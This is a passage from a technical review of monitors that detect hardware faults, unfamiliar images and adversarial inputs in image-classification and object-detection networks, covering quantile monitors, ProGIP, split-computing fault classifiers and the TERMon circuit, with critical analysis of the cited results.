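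The other layer should be in the first half of the network, where a change to the image can already be detected. If the early layer looks normal and the late one does not, a memory fault probably occurred between them. If both look abnormal, the cause could be the image or a memory fault before the early layer. The size of the shift helps to distinguish these two causes.

The best quantile also depends on the layer's position. A fault near the end of the network can't spread to many other channels, so only the highest quantiles are likely to reveal it. The same is true in a shallow network such as AlexNet. The minimum is of little use for finding peak shifts in ReLU networks because ReLU removes large negative values.

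Watching the last layers mattered less for the SSD networks than for the others, because most of the faults that changed their output occurred in early layers. The best choice of layers therefore depends on where harmful faults occur, and a developer would have to repeat the search for each network.

### How well it separates the causes

Geissler and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, and three object-detection networks, Yolo, SSD and RetinaNet. Object detectors draw a box around each object they find and label it. The researchers trained one version of each detector on Coco, a collection of everyday scenes, and another on Kitti, a collection of driving scenes.

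The memory faults were single bit flips in a stored weight or in the memory that holds activations during inference. The altered images had noise, blur or reduced contrast, each at three strengths. A fault counted as an error only if it changed a classifier's predicted class or caused an object-detection network to produce at least one more false or missed object in the image.

Counting errors image by image can reveal failures that an average hides. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) reports that bit flips in the activations of one object-detection network changed the usual accuracy measures by less than 0.1%, yet 0.7% of the images lost more than 30% of their correctly detected objects. Geissler and colleagues used an even stricter criterion, which counts one extra box as much as an entire missed row of cars.

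The table shows how well the monitor classified errors as memory faults or altered inputs. A diagnosis counts as correct only if the category is right, and precision and recall are both averages over the two categories.

| Network and data | Precision, all quantiles | Recall, all quantiles | Precision, reduced set | Recall, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo, Coco | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.6% | 96.3% |
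| Yolo, Kitti | 97.5% | 99.3% | 92.1% | 96.4% |
| SSD, Coco | 97.2% | 98.5% | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| SSD, Kitti | 97.1% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 97.7% |
| RetinaNet, Coco | 95.7% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 94.6% |
| RetinaNet, Kitti | 97.3% | 98.2% | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.3% | 99.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 98.3% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.0% |

With all the quantiles, category precision was above 95% and recall above 94% for every network. The reduced versions used only two to four quantiles and lost at most about five percentage points. This is strong evidence that activations can distinguish memory faults from altered inputs, at least when the faults resemble those tested.

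Some types of fault were harder to identify. The most common mistake was a false report of noise, and for ResNet-50 only 75.8% of the noise diagnoses were correct. ResNet-50 tolerates noise well, so noise probably caused few errors in the test, and a modest number of false reports would then be enough to lower the precision. Memory faults had the lowest recall of any type, at 90.6% for RetinaNet on Coco, where the monitor missed or mislabelled almost one in ten.

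Reading a few quantiles added between 0.3% and 1.6% to the inference time of the object-detection networks. It added 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet, because these smaller networks need less computation. DeepDyve's small checking network might therefore be a reasonable alternative for AlexNet, although it can't identify the cause.

### What the test left out

Random bit flips changed the output in only about 1% to 3% of runs. With 100 images and 100 faults per image, this would give 100 to 300 errors per experiment, which is not much to train a monitor on. Geissler and colleagues therefore added many runs with flips only in the three highest exponent bits, where a single flip can produce an enormous value. These extra faults made peak shifts far more common than among random flips.

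This probably distorts the results less than it seems to, because the DOC experiments found that the top exponent bit causes nearly all the errors from random flips in networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. A larger concern is that the results may not extend to other kinds of damage. Quantized networks cannot represent extreme values, and range limits caught few of the harmful random flips in DeepDyve's 8-bit networks. An attacker's sign flips, which do harm through many moderate errors, might look more like a bulk shift.

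The test data contained about two faulty cases for every clean one, which makes precision look much better than it would be in use. For Yolo on Kitti, precision for detecting any kind of error was 97.4% and recall was 99.2%. If the ratio was exactly two to one, these figures imply false alarms on about 5% of clean cases. At that false alarm rate, if one inference in a thousand were faulty, only about 2% of alarms would be correct.

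The memory-fault category also includes both transient flips in activations and lasting flips in weights. The repeat run and the hash described earlier can tell them apart, so an operator could use the quantile monitor to decide when to run those tests.

None of the altered images were adversarial. An ordinary attack might cause a bulk shift that the monitor would detect, but an attacker who knew about the monitor could look for a disturbance that keeps the quantiles within their bounds. This would be easier against the reduced version, which checks only a few numbers. The test also included no images of unfamiliar objects. The tree has no category for other causes, so it would classify such an image as normal or as one of its existing fault classes.

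### When a soft error hits the OOD detector

In all these experiments, the fault was in the network and the monitor was working properly. But a detector for unfamiliar inputs runs on the same hardware, and a soft error can change its decision too. In *ProGIP*, Joshi, So and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in two detectors that adjust the pixels before scoring an image: ODIN and a version of the Mahalanobis detector that uses the logits.

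Both detectors run the network in three stages: a first forward pass that classifies the image, a backward pass that calculates the gradient for shifting the pixels, and a second forward pass that scores the shifted image. A flip in a high exponent bit has different effects depending on when it happens:

| Stage with the fault | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| First forward pass | Possibly the wrong class, and a gradient near zero | Possibly the wrong class, and a huge gradient |
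| Backward pass | A huge gradient | A huge gradient |
| Second forward pass | A score near 1 | A hugely negative score, or NaN |

The confidence has a gradient near zero because the fault produces huge logits. These make the confidence exactly 1, as a damaged weight did earlier, and small changes to the pixels don't change it. The Mahalanobis score keeps falling as the logits move away from the class means, so its gradient is very large.

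The same fault in the second forward pass can push ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector towards opposite mistakes. ODIN's high temperature brings all normal scores close to 1 divided by the number of classes. For a CIFAR-10 network, the scores averaged 0.10104 on familiar images and 0.10082 on unfamiliar ones. A fault could raise the score almost to 1, so ODIN would accept an unfamiliar image as very familiar. In the Mahalanobis detector, a fault produced a score of −2.2 × 10^11, which would make an ordinary image look extremely unfamiliar.

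The average Mahalanobis scores without a fault were −172 for familiar images and −126 for unfamiliar ones. This is odd, because the method assumes familiar images score higher. A few extreme scores might have pulled down the average, or the two numbers might be swapped. Either way, both are tiny compared with the score after the fault.

### Separating faults from unfamiliar images

Joshi and colleagues add two checks. The first tests the largest gradient value before the detector shifts the pixels, and reports a fault if that value is below 10^−11 in ODIN or above an upper limit in either detector. It has to run then because the next step keeps only the sign of each gradient value. After that step, a value of a billion has the same effect as a value of one, which hides the evidence of a fault even though some of the signs may be wrong.

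The second check adds another threshold to the final score. With δ as the usual threshold for unfamiliar images and δ_F as the threshold for faults, the rules are:

| Decision | ODIN score S | Mahalanobis score M |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | δ < S ≤ δ_F | M > δ |
| Unfamiliar | S ≤ δ | δ_F < M ≤ δ |
| Faulty | S > δ_F | M ≤ δ_F |

The cause of an alarm affects what the operator does next. Someone who collects unfamiliar images for retraining shouldn't add an ordinary picture that was flagged because of a soft error. After a fault alarm, the system can repeat the computation, or only the second forward pass if the second check raised the alarm. Frequent fault alarms might also lead an engineer to adjust the processor's voltage or clock speed, which affect the soft-error rate.

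Both checks also look for infinity and NaN. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN score never counts as below the threshold, and a detector without this check can accept the image as familiar. The Mahalanobis detector often produces NaN because it squares its inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, squaring any number above about 1.8 × 10^19 gives infinity, and later steps can turn infinity into NaN.

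Joshi and colleagues tested the method with 3.6 million soft errors in three CIFAR-10 networks, each flipping one random bit in one output of a randomly chosen layer. The unfamiliar images were downsized Tiny ImageNet pictures. Without protection, 7,673 flips led to a wrong class and 10,217 to a wrong decision about whether the image was familiar. More than half of the failures were therefore in the detector's decision, partly because two of the three stages serve only the detector.

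ProGIP caught 97.7% of these failures and increased the running time by 0.84% on average. A version of Ranger that checks activation limits throughout the network without correcting anything caught 98.4% but increased the running time by 135%. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that better-optimized software could reduce Ranger's overhead, but it would still have to check far more values than ProGIP.

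The NaN check caught 79% of all failures in the Mahalanobis detector but only 5% in ODIN, where the limits on gradients and scores accounted for most detections. Joshi (2024), a master's thesis on a smaller, earlier version of the study, reports a detection rate of 98.8% overall and about 96.8% with the NaN cases left out, so the limits are useful even without the NaN check.

### Faults that still look like unfamiliar images

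ProGIP identifies a fault by how extreme its effects are. This works well because flips in the top exponent bit caused 92% of the failures. It works badly for less extreme faults, catching none of the 37 failures from sign flips, none of the 27 from mantissa flips and only about 9% of those from flips in the four lowest exponent bits.

Many faults that lower ODIN's score also go undetected, because the second check flags only scores that are too high. The detector then labels a familiar image as unfamiliar, which may be safer than accepting a wrong answer but still misleads the operator about the cause. ProGIP might also mistake an altered input for a hardware fault, since by the theorem on ReLU networks, input values far outside the normal range can produce huge logits in a sound network. The experiments did not test this, because the Tiny ImageNet pictures had ordinary pixel values.

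The absence of false fault alarms also reflects how Joshi and colleagues set the limits. They increased the margin in steps until fault-free test images, both familiar and unfamiliar, caused no false alarms, and settled on three times the most extreme value found on training images. The result therefore doesn't show how often new images would exceed the limits. They acknowledge that they have no good way to choose the smallest safe margin without extra test data.

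The experiments covered only temporary faults in computation, on the assumption that error-correcting codes protect the memory. A damaged weight would affect both forward passes, so repeating the computation would not help.

### Protecting the monitor

Adding another detection method can hide the evidence that a monitor relies on. ReAct improves the detection of unfamiliar images by capping large activations near the end of the network at a fixed limit. When Joshi and colleagues combined ReAct with ODIN, the original two checks caught only 46% of the failures, because ReAct had reduced the enormous values to ordinary ones before the checks could detect them.

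The errors remained because a huge activation in one layer affects many neurons in the next, and some of them become hugely negative. ReAct limits the positive values but not the negative ones. As a result, faults that would have made ODIN accept an unfamiliar image now tended to make it reject a familiar one. The detection rate rose to 98% with an added check on the activations just before ReAct. A quantile monitor could have the same problem if Ranger had already reduced a peak to its normal limit, so the monitor should read the activations before Ranger changes them.

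The monitor's stored numbers can also change. In the example with ten channels, the upper bound for the maximum was 15. If the top exponent bit of this number flips, the bound becomes almost zero and the monitor reports a memory fault on every image, which an operator would notice quickly. If the second exponent bit flips instead, the bound rises to about 2.8 × 10^20. A channel sum of 5,000 then scores 0.12, well below 0.5, and the monitor treats it as normal. This failure causes no alarms, so it could go unnoticed for months.

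Errors can also arise during the monitor's calculations. When Geissler and colleagues summed the activations of damaged feature maps, the result was infinity or NaN in 0.2% to 5.1% of runs. These cases are easy to detect, but only if the monitor checks its results before passing them to the decision tree.

Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, describe a checker designed with such failures in mind. It checks large matrix multiplications in networks that use 8-bit integers. If the processor reports that A × B = C, the checker picks a random vector r and tests whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. If the two differ, a second stage tries to locate and correct the error. A fault in the checker may raise an alarm when C is correct, but the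 second stage then finds no error to correct, and the system repeats the multiplication. Napolean and colleagues also recommend taking a processor out of service only after repeated alarms.

A hardware fault that makes this checker miss an error matters only if the multiplication is wrong at the same time, which is unlikely if the faults are independent. But a software bug can affect every check. Napolean and colleagues found several in their own system. In one, the checker stored some results under a matrix's memory address. When a new matrix took the same address, the checker used the old results, which corrupted its calculations. Their small tests never reused an address, so the bug appeared only with very large matrices. They warn that a faulty verifier is worse than none because it creates false confidence.

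Protecting a small monitor can take little computation. The reduced quantile monitor uses a few bounds and its tree's thresholds, so a device could store several copies of these values and compare them before each inference. It could also occasionally test the whole monitor on activations recorded during a known fault. If the monitor raises no alarm, it has stopped working properly, even if it still reports every camera image as normal.

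## Telling hardware faults from attacks in a split network

The quantile monitor could tell memory faults from noise and blur, but Geissler and colleagues did not test it on attacks. In *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026) try to separate hardware faults from attacks in networks that run partly on a small device and partly on a server.

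### Dividing the work

Large networks can be too slow for a phone or a drone, or drain its battery too quickly. Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia (2021), in *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications*, survey a compromise in which the device runs the first layers, called the head H, and a server runs the remaining ones, called the tail T. For an image x, the device computes a feature map z and the server computes the answer ŷ:

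z = H(x)

ŷ = T(z)

*BottleFit* (2022) describes one inference step by step. The device takes a photograph, runs the head and sends the compressed result over a wireless link. The server then runs the tail and sends back a label.

Compression is necessary because an early layer's output can be larger than the photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, but 256 channels of 56 × 56 have about 800,000. Developers therefore add an encoder at the end of the head and a decoder at the start of the tail. The encoder reduces the number of channels and stores each value in 8 bits. If it reduced the 256 channels to three of the same size, the device would send about 9,400 values.

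This lowers accuracy somewhat. The split versions of ResNet-50 in these experiments classify 60.8% of ImageNet images correctly with one channel, 73.6% with three and 75.5% with 12. *SC2 Benchmark* (2022) reports that existing splitting methods often do worse than compressing the data and running the whole network on the server.

The server receives only the feature map, so a monitor there has to work without the image. An abnormal map may come from a faulty device processing a normal image or from a working device processing an altered one. Esposito and colleagues want the monitor to distinguish these cases because a fault calls for a self-test and perhaps maintenance, while an attack calls for rejecting the input or giving its source less weight.

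Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025) proposed other responses for a self-driving car in an earlier version of the project, *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*. If the hardware is faulty, the car can send its raw sensor data to a server that runs the whole network. If an attacker is altering the transmitted data, the car can encrypt the wireless channel and meanwhile run a small network on board. Their slides, *AI-based approach for classifying the anomalies in the split computing-based system* (2025), also recommend stronger encryption. But the attack they simulated alters the image before it reaches the head, so encryption would only protect an already corrupted map on its way to the server.

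### How one faulty core corrupts a layer

Many of the earlier experiments flipped a single bit in a weight or an activation. Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Supervised Compression for Split Computing*, model a defective arithmetic unit instead. A graphics processor computes a convolutional layer as a large matrix multiplication, dividing the result into blocks called tiles and distributing them among groups of cores. A faulty core can corrupt several values in every tile its group computes.

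Two rates describe the extent of the damage. The block error rate is the share of tiles computed by the affected group, and the neuron error rate is the share of wrong values within each of those tiles. Multiplying them gives the share of wrong values in the whole layer:

bit error rate = block error rate × neuron error rate

Suppose a layer's output has 4,096 values in 16 tiles of 256. If the faulty group computes 8 of the tiles and corrupts 16 values in each, the block error rate is 50%, and 6.25% of the values in each affected tile are wrong. That makes 128 wrong values, or about 3.1% of the layer. On a small processor with only one group of cores, a fault in that group gives a block error rate of 100%, because the group computes every tile.

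Esposito and colleagues used block error rates from 20% to 100% and neuron error rates from 2% to 10%, so each simulated fault corrupted between 0.4% and 10% of a layer's values. In each of these values they flipped the sign bit, an exponent bit or one of the four highest mantissa bits. They left out the lower mantissa bits, which have little effect.

Compression makes such faults more harmful. When Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues corrupted feature maps in the head, the split networks with reduced channels lost 47–50% of their accuracy on average, compared with 16% for the first layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. They attribute much of this to the conversion to 8 bits. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Split Computing Deep Neural Networks*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues explain that the encoder sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the current map.

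Suppose the normal values lie between 0 and 10. The encoder divides this range into 255 steps of about 0.04, which preserves most of the detail. If a fault adds a value of 10,000, each step becomes about 39, and every normal value rounds to zero. The server then receives a single peak on an otherwise flat map.

### The attack and the three labels

The simulated attacker knows the head completely and can query the tail, but cannot see inside the tail or change the transmitted feature map. The attack alters the photograph in small steps that increase the map's overall magnitude, and stops when the server's label changes or after 300 steps. Any wrong label counts as a success. Esposito and colleagues describe the changes as visually negligible, but only the valid pixel range limits their total size.

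The data came from 2,500 ImageNet photographs, and the researchers repeated the experiment on six versions of the split ResNet-50. They collected three sets of feature maps for each version:

- **Clean:** one map from each photograph, or 2,500 in total.
- **Faulty:** 4,800 maps from 1,600 simulated faults, each applied to three randomly chosen photographs.
- **Adversarial:** 5,000 maps from two attacks on each photograph, with different numbers of steps.

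They removed maps containing NaN, which a one-line check would catch anyway, and downsampled the larger sets to the size of the smallest. This left about 6,000 maps for training, 750 for validation and 750 for testing.

The classifier is a small network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 48 neurons in the three-channel version. It takes the map's values as one long list and assigns one of the three labels. "Faulty" means that the researchers injected a fault, whether or not it changed the prediction, so the label identifies a cause but doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

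### Results for the six versions

The F1-score combines the precision P and the recall R for each label:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows each version's overall F1-score, the extra operations the classifier requires, and the main results from the confusion matrices, which record how often each kind of map received each label.

| Channels | F1-score | Extra operations | Clean maps labelled adversarial | Adversarial maps labelled clean | Faulty maps labelled faulty |
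|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.04% | 26.59% | 15.66% | 13.06% | 96.28% |
| 2 | 96.66% | 26.74% | 6.43% | 2.86% | 97.52% |
| 3 | 97.84% | 31.07% | 4.42% | 2.01% | 96.69% |
| 6 | 96.09% | 33.33% | 5.22% | 6.53% | 99.59% |
| 9 | 98.51% | 34.32% | 0.40% | 4.02% | 95.04% |
| 12 | 98.65% | 34.52% | 0.80% | 4.02% | 97.93% |

Esposito and colleagues recommend the three-channel version as the best compromise between accuracy and computation. It rarely confused faults with attacks, labelling 2.04% of the faulty maps adversarial and 0.03% of the adversarial maps faulty. Telling adversarial maps from clean ones was harder. None of the six versions labelled a clean map faulty.

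Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. With equally sized classes, the confusion matrix for the three-channel version gives an average F1-score of about 96.8%, not the reported 97.84%. In the 12-channel matrix, the row for adversarial maps adds up to only 91%, so at least one entry must be wrong. These discrepancies don't change the general result, but they make the exact ranking doubtful, as does the standard error of about 0.6 percentage points for a score near 97% on 750 maps.

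The 31.07% overhead is also hard to reconcile with such a small classifier. Even if each of the three channels had 112 × 112 values, the first hidden layer would need about 4.8 million multiplications, while an ordinary ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion for one image. This suggests an unusual way of counting operations. The actual delay may still be small, since the classifier can run in parallel with the tail.

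Esposito and colleagues compared their classifier with two detectors from earlier sections, adapted to the compressed maps. The Mahalanobis method had F1-scores between 64% and 90% and needed at least 178% more operations. The first stage of DOC, which adds up activations, needed less than 0.25% more operations but had F1-scores between 45% and 87%.

Three of DOC's six scores were exactly 66.67%, the score a detector gets by flagging every map when half the maps are normal (50% precision and 100% recall). The alarm threshold may have been unsuitable for compressed maps, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well activation sums could work here.

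### What the feature maps look like

The researchers also compared the distributions of values in the three classes. These are the results for the three-channel version after rescaling:

| Class | Standard deviation | Minimum | Maximum | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | −4.91 | 6.96 | 3.63 |
| Faulty | 0.11 | −2.84 | 3.77 | 74.17 |
| Adversarial | 0.74 | −7.44 | 7.94 | 2.88 |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, increases as a map gets closer to a reference, which here is the average of all the clean maps. Surprisingly, the faulty maps are much closer to this average than the clean maps are. This is probably because averaging over thousands of photographs removes most of their individual detail and leaves a fairly flat map, and a faulty map whose normal values have all been squeezed together is also nearly flat. PSNR therefore separates the classes well, but a high value is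 a poor sign that a map is healthy.

These faults differ from the peak shifts in the previous section because the faulty maps have a smaller range than the clean ones. A rule that works on activations inside the network may therefore fail on the same fault after compression.

A better encoder could remove this evidence. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues propose cutting off each channel's values below the 5th percentile and above the 95th before setting the scale. This keeps an extreme value from flattening the map, which should help the tail, but the classifier would probably need retraining. Faulty maps also carry signals other than small standard deviations. In the two-channel version, the classifier still recognized 97.52% of the faulty maps, even though their standard deviation was 0.65, close to the 0.72 for clean maps.

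The attacks changed the distribution only slightly. Esposito and colleagues say their classifier missed some attacks because the attack is designed to make its maps as similar as possible to clean ones. But the published procedure makes the map larger and stops as soon as the label changes, which may keep some disturbances small but doesn't maximize similarity. An adaptive attacker who knew about the classifier could look for images that it also labels "clean". The study did not test this.

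Some of the differences may also come from the preprocessing, which the researchers describe applying separately to the three sets of maps. If that included rescaling each set by its own mean and standard deviation, the classifier could have learned traces of the rescaling. A server couldn't reproduce this rescaling in use, because it would have to know a map's class first. The researchers also mention using parameters from the training data, so it is unclear whether they rescaled each set by its own statistics.

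### The two-label study and repeated photographs

The 2025 study assumed that every map was already corrupted, so its classifier only had to choose between "faulty" and "adversarial". A server would need another detector to decide when to run the classifier. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 93.91% with six channels, 90.12% with two and 87.45% with 12, but only about 76% with three or nine.

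Adding the "clean" label made the task more realistic, and the results still improved. The version with three channels had the worst accuracy in 2025 but was the recommended one in 2026, while the version with six channels went from best to second worst. The number of channels therefore probably doesn't explain the earlier differences. The 2025 study used only 50 photographs, which Esposito and colleagues suggested might explain why most versions tended to label faulty maps as adversarial.

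Having so few photographs also makes the test less reliable. The researchers collected 300 adversarial maps from each one at successive steps of the same attack, so neighbouring maps would have been almost identical. After sampling, the training, validation and test sets held 7,766 maps, or about 155 per photograph. Unless the researchers put all of a photograph's maps in the same set, the classifier would have trained on near copies of many test maps. They report stratifying the split by class, which doesn't prevent this.

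The 2026 study has 50 times as many photographs, but its description doesn't mention keeping the training and test photographs separate either. If the researchers split the maps at random, then for each adversarial test map there was an 80% chance that the training data included the clean map of the same photograph, and about a 40% chance that it included the other attacked version.

The effect of this overlap is less obvious than in 2025. Seeing another attacked version of the same photograph in training could help the classifier give the right label, but seeing a clean version could mislead it, since the maps may be very similar but have different labels. Testing on photographs that are entirely absent from training would settle the question and better match the inputs a device receives in use.

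### When almost every map is clean

The test had equal numbers of clean, faulty and adversarial maps. In use, most maps would be clean, so false alarms would be a much larger problem, as with the earlier detectors. If a million maps included 1,000 faulty and 1,000 adversarial ones, the three-channel version would correctly identify about 980 attacks but also label about 44,100 clean maps adversarial, so only about 2% of its attack alarms would be correct.

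The "faulty" label might be far more trustworthy, because no clean map received it. But the test contained only about 250 clean maps, so the true rate of clean maps labelled "faulty" could still be as high as about 1.2%. Even at 1%, fewer than one in ten "faulty" labels would be correct in this example. Computing the same maps for a few thousand more clean photographs would give a much better estimate with little effort.

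A developer can partly correct for rare causes with Bayes' rule. If p is the classifier's probability for each label and it was trained on equal classes, the corrected odds of an attack are

(p_adversarial / p_clean) × (attack rate / clean rate)

Suppose the classifier gives 0.98 to "adversarial" and 0.02 to "clean", odds of 49:1 for an attack. If there are 998 clean maps for every attack, the odds fall to 49:998, so the probability of an attack is about 5%. This correction assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated and that someone can estimate the attack rate, which is difficult because an attacker can change it at will.

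### A foggy image has no label

The classifier has to divide its probability among "clean", "faulty" and "adversarial", even when none of them fits. For example, a photograph taken in fog involves no attack and may come from a working device. "Clean" is arguably the least wrong label, but it would hide a change that might be causing errors. Labelling the photograph "faulty" would send an engineer to test a working device, and labelling it "adversarial" could make the server reject every image until the fog cleared.

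These experiments don't show which label the classifier would give to fog. The attacks moved the maps only slightly away from clean ones, so the classifier might well confuse a moderate change in the weather with an attack. The training data included blurred and horizontally flipped maps for variety, but these kept their original labels. Blurring a clean map teaches the classifier to ignore some variation, but not to report a natural shift.

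Some other problems in split networks have no label. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (Okada and Nishio, 2026) studies three causes: differences between users' surroundings, lost data packets, and noise that a device adds on purpose to protect privacy. A device in the countryside may see more animals and fewer vehicles than the training data contained. Lost packets damage the feature map after the device has computed it correctly, so labeling the device "faulty" would identify the wrong component.

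Okada and Nishio's remedy is a small trainable network on the device that corrects the feature map before transmission. With it, a CIFAR-10 classifier kept over 90% accuracy when 75% of packets were lost. But the correction changes the maps that the server receives, so a monitor trained on uncorrected maps might label the corrected ones abnormal.

A fault correctly labeled "faulty" may still be deliberate, because the labels of Esposito and colleagues describe how a map became corrupted, not whether anyone caused it deliberately. *AFarePart* (2025) describes attackers who flip bits by disturbing a processor's voltage or aiming electromagnetic pulses at its memory. In such a case, the operator would need both a hardware test and a security investigation.

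Adding a fourth label for natural shift would help with the kinds of shift included in training, but the classifier would still assign any other cause to one of its four labels. A separate test could first check whether a map resembles any of the training classes and return "unknown" if it doesn't. Low softmax probability can't reliably replace this test, because this classifier, like any other, can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

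The server can also test the device if it has a copy of the head. When a map looks suspicious, the server can request the original photograph, run the head itself and compare the two maps, allowing for small numerical differences between processors. If the maps match, the cause lies in the image; otherwise, the device or the connection is at fault. Sending the photograph uses more bandwidth and reduces privacy, and the comparison still doesn't distinguish fog from an attack. The server could check neighbouring frames for that, since fog normally affects all of them.

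## One monitor tested on all three sources

Esposito and colleagues covered hardware faults and attacks in their split network, but not natural changes such as fog. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku tested one monitor on damaged weights, unfamiliar images and adversarial inputs. The monitor is a small circuit for devices such as remote sensors and satellites, and it checks each inference using only eight numbers. In their tests, it caught nearly all the harmful weight damage but missed most of the unfamiliar and adversarial images.

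### Eight numbers and their normal ranges

The eight numbers, or features, come from four points in the network:

| Point in the network | Features |
|---|---|
| Input image | Mean and standard deviation of the pixel values |
| First convolutional layer | Mean activation, and the share of activations that are zero |
| First fully connected layer, where every neuron receives all the previous layer's outputs | Largest activation |
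| Output | Confidence, margin between the two largest probabilities, and entropy |

A circuit can compute all of them as the values stream past, without storing a whole layer or running the network again.

Before deployment, the developer runs clean images through the uncorrupted network, groups them by predicted class, and sets a normal range for each feature in each class. If α is the permitted false-positive rate and d is the number of features, the range runs from the α/(2d) quantile to the 1 − α/(2d) quantile. With α = 1% and d = 8, these are the 0.0625th and 99.9375th percentiles. During use, the monitor flags an inference if any feature falls outside its range for the predicted class.

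Each feature's range excludes 0.125% of the clean images used to set it, so the eight features together flag at most 1% of those images. On 8,000 new test images, they flagged 1.03%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so only about three images lie beyond each bound, and its position depends on a few unusual photographs.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, had already used ranges for each predicted class, but on every neuron of the layers they watched. They built the ranges only from images that the network classified correctly, whereas TERMon uses every image assigned to the class. They point out that a value inside the range doesn't prove that the image belongs to the class, although a value outside it is unlike the training data. This limit applies to both methods but matters more for TERMon, because many different images can share the same eight numbers.

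Checking each feature separately works best when a problem affects only one or two of them. With eight independent, normally distributed features and a false-positive rate of 1%, TERMon's bounds lie 3.23 standard deviations from the mean. A detector that adds up the eight squared deviations would need a threshold of 20.1 for the same rate. If one feature is 3.5 standard deviations off and the other seven contribute a typical total of 7, the sum is 19.25, so only TERMon flags the inference. If all eight features are 2 standard deviations off, the sum is 32 and only the summed detector flags it.

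### The range check as a bit pattern

The circuit stores each class's ranges as a pattern of ones, zeros and "don't care" positions, written here as asterisks, which match either digit. For example, a feature with whole-number values might normally range from 2 to 6 for cats and from 4 to 9 for dogs. The circuit compares the value with the thresholds 1, 3, 6 and 9, in that order, and outputs a 1 for each threshold the value exceeds and a 0 for each it doesn't. The pattern for cats is 1\*00 and the pattern for dogs is 11\*0. A value of 5 gives 1100, which fits both classes, while a value of 8 gives 1110, which fits only dogs.

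With ten classes, each feature needs 20 thresholds, so the eight features produce 160 bits. The circuit compares these bits with all ten class patterns at once and reaches a decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at its top speed. The bit comparison gave the same decision as an ordinary numerical range check on every inference tested.

This exactness depends on putting the thresholds at the ends of the ranges. When Sateesan and Dushku tried equally spaced thresholds, each range had to widen to the nearest threshold, and detection of one serious weight fault fell from 66.6% to 2.0%. An earlier design compressed the features into a short code that kept their direction but lost their size. It flagged 0.27% of house-number photographs, compared with 0.71% of clean images. *Mahalanobis++* gained accuracy by discarding the same kind of information, so whether size is useful depends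 on the features and the type of failure.

The main argument for a separate circuit is that compromised or overloaded software cannot delay the circuit's response. The prototype only partly achieves this, because an ordinary processor still runs the network and calculates the eight features. Malicious software on that processor could send the circuit eight normal-looking numbers. The threat model excludes such tampering, and the two clock cycles don't include the time to calculate the features.

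### Flags follow the lost accuracy

The test network has about 600,000 weights and classifies 84.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Sateesan and Dushku ran three separate series of random bit flips in its 32-bit floating-point (FP32) weights, with the flips accumulating within each series. At six points in each series, they measured accuracy and the share of inferences that the monitor flagged. Each cell below gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, followed by the flag rate.

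| Flips so far | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0; 1.0% | 0.0; 1.0% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.0; 1.0% | 72.7; 100% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 50 | 49.6; 66.6% | 72.7; 100% | −0.1; 1.0% |
| 100 | 49.6; 66.5% | 72.7; 100% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 200 | 49.6; 66.6% | 73.3; 100% | 0.0; 1.1% |
| 500 | 61.8; 81.4% | 73.3; 100% | 73.7; 100% |

The number of flips is a poor indicator of harm. Ten flips ruined the network in series 2, while 200 had no effect in series 3. The flag rate is a better indicator. The monitor flagged the eight harmless versions about as often as the uncorrupted network, and the ten harmful ones on 66.5% to 100% of inferences, averaging 88.1%.

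Like Ranger, TERMon benefits from the fact that harmful flips in FP32 weights tend to produce huge activations. A simple calculation suggests why the flag rate tracks the accuracy so closely. Suppose that a damaged weight takes over a share h of the inferences, and that the network then does no better than chance on them, which is 10% with ten classes. The lost accuracy is

h × (84 − 10) percentage points

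For h = 66.6%, this gives a loss of 49.3 points, compared with a measured 49.6. For h = 81.4%, it gives 60.2, compared with 61.8. The flags therefore probably fall on the inferences controlled by the damaged weight, though the published results don't show whether the flagged answers were the wrong ones.

The ten harmful versions are weaker evidence than ten independent faults would be, because each version in a series inherits the earlier flips. The loss in series 1 stayed at 49.6 points from 50 to 200 flips, so a single flip may account for all three results. No version lost between 0.2 and 49.6 points, so losses in that range are untested. By the calculation above, a fault that took control of 5% of inferences would cause a loss of 3.7 points and raise the flag rate to about 6%. A fault that caused the same loss through many moderate errors might not raise the flag rate at all.

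The monitor also misses nearly all the ordinary mistakes of an uncorrupted network. The network misclassifies 16% of clean images, but the monitor flags only about 1% of all clean images. Even if every flagged image were misclassified, the monitor would catch at most about 6% of the mistakes.

### Why most altered and unfamiliar images look normal

Sateesan and Dushku compared TERMon with a Mahalanobis detector that used the same eight features and had a similar false-positive rate. If both did badly, the problem would probably be the features rather than the decision rule.

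| Test | TERMon | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight damage costing 49.6 points | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 76.2% | 27.6% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 16.1% | 2.5% |
| Successful FGSM attacks | 1.3% | About 1% |

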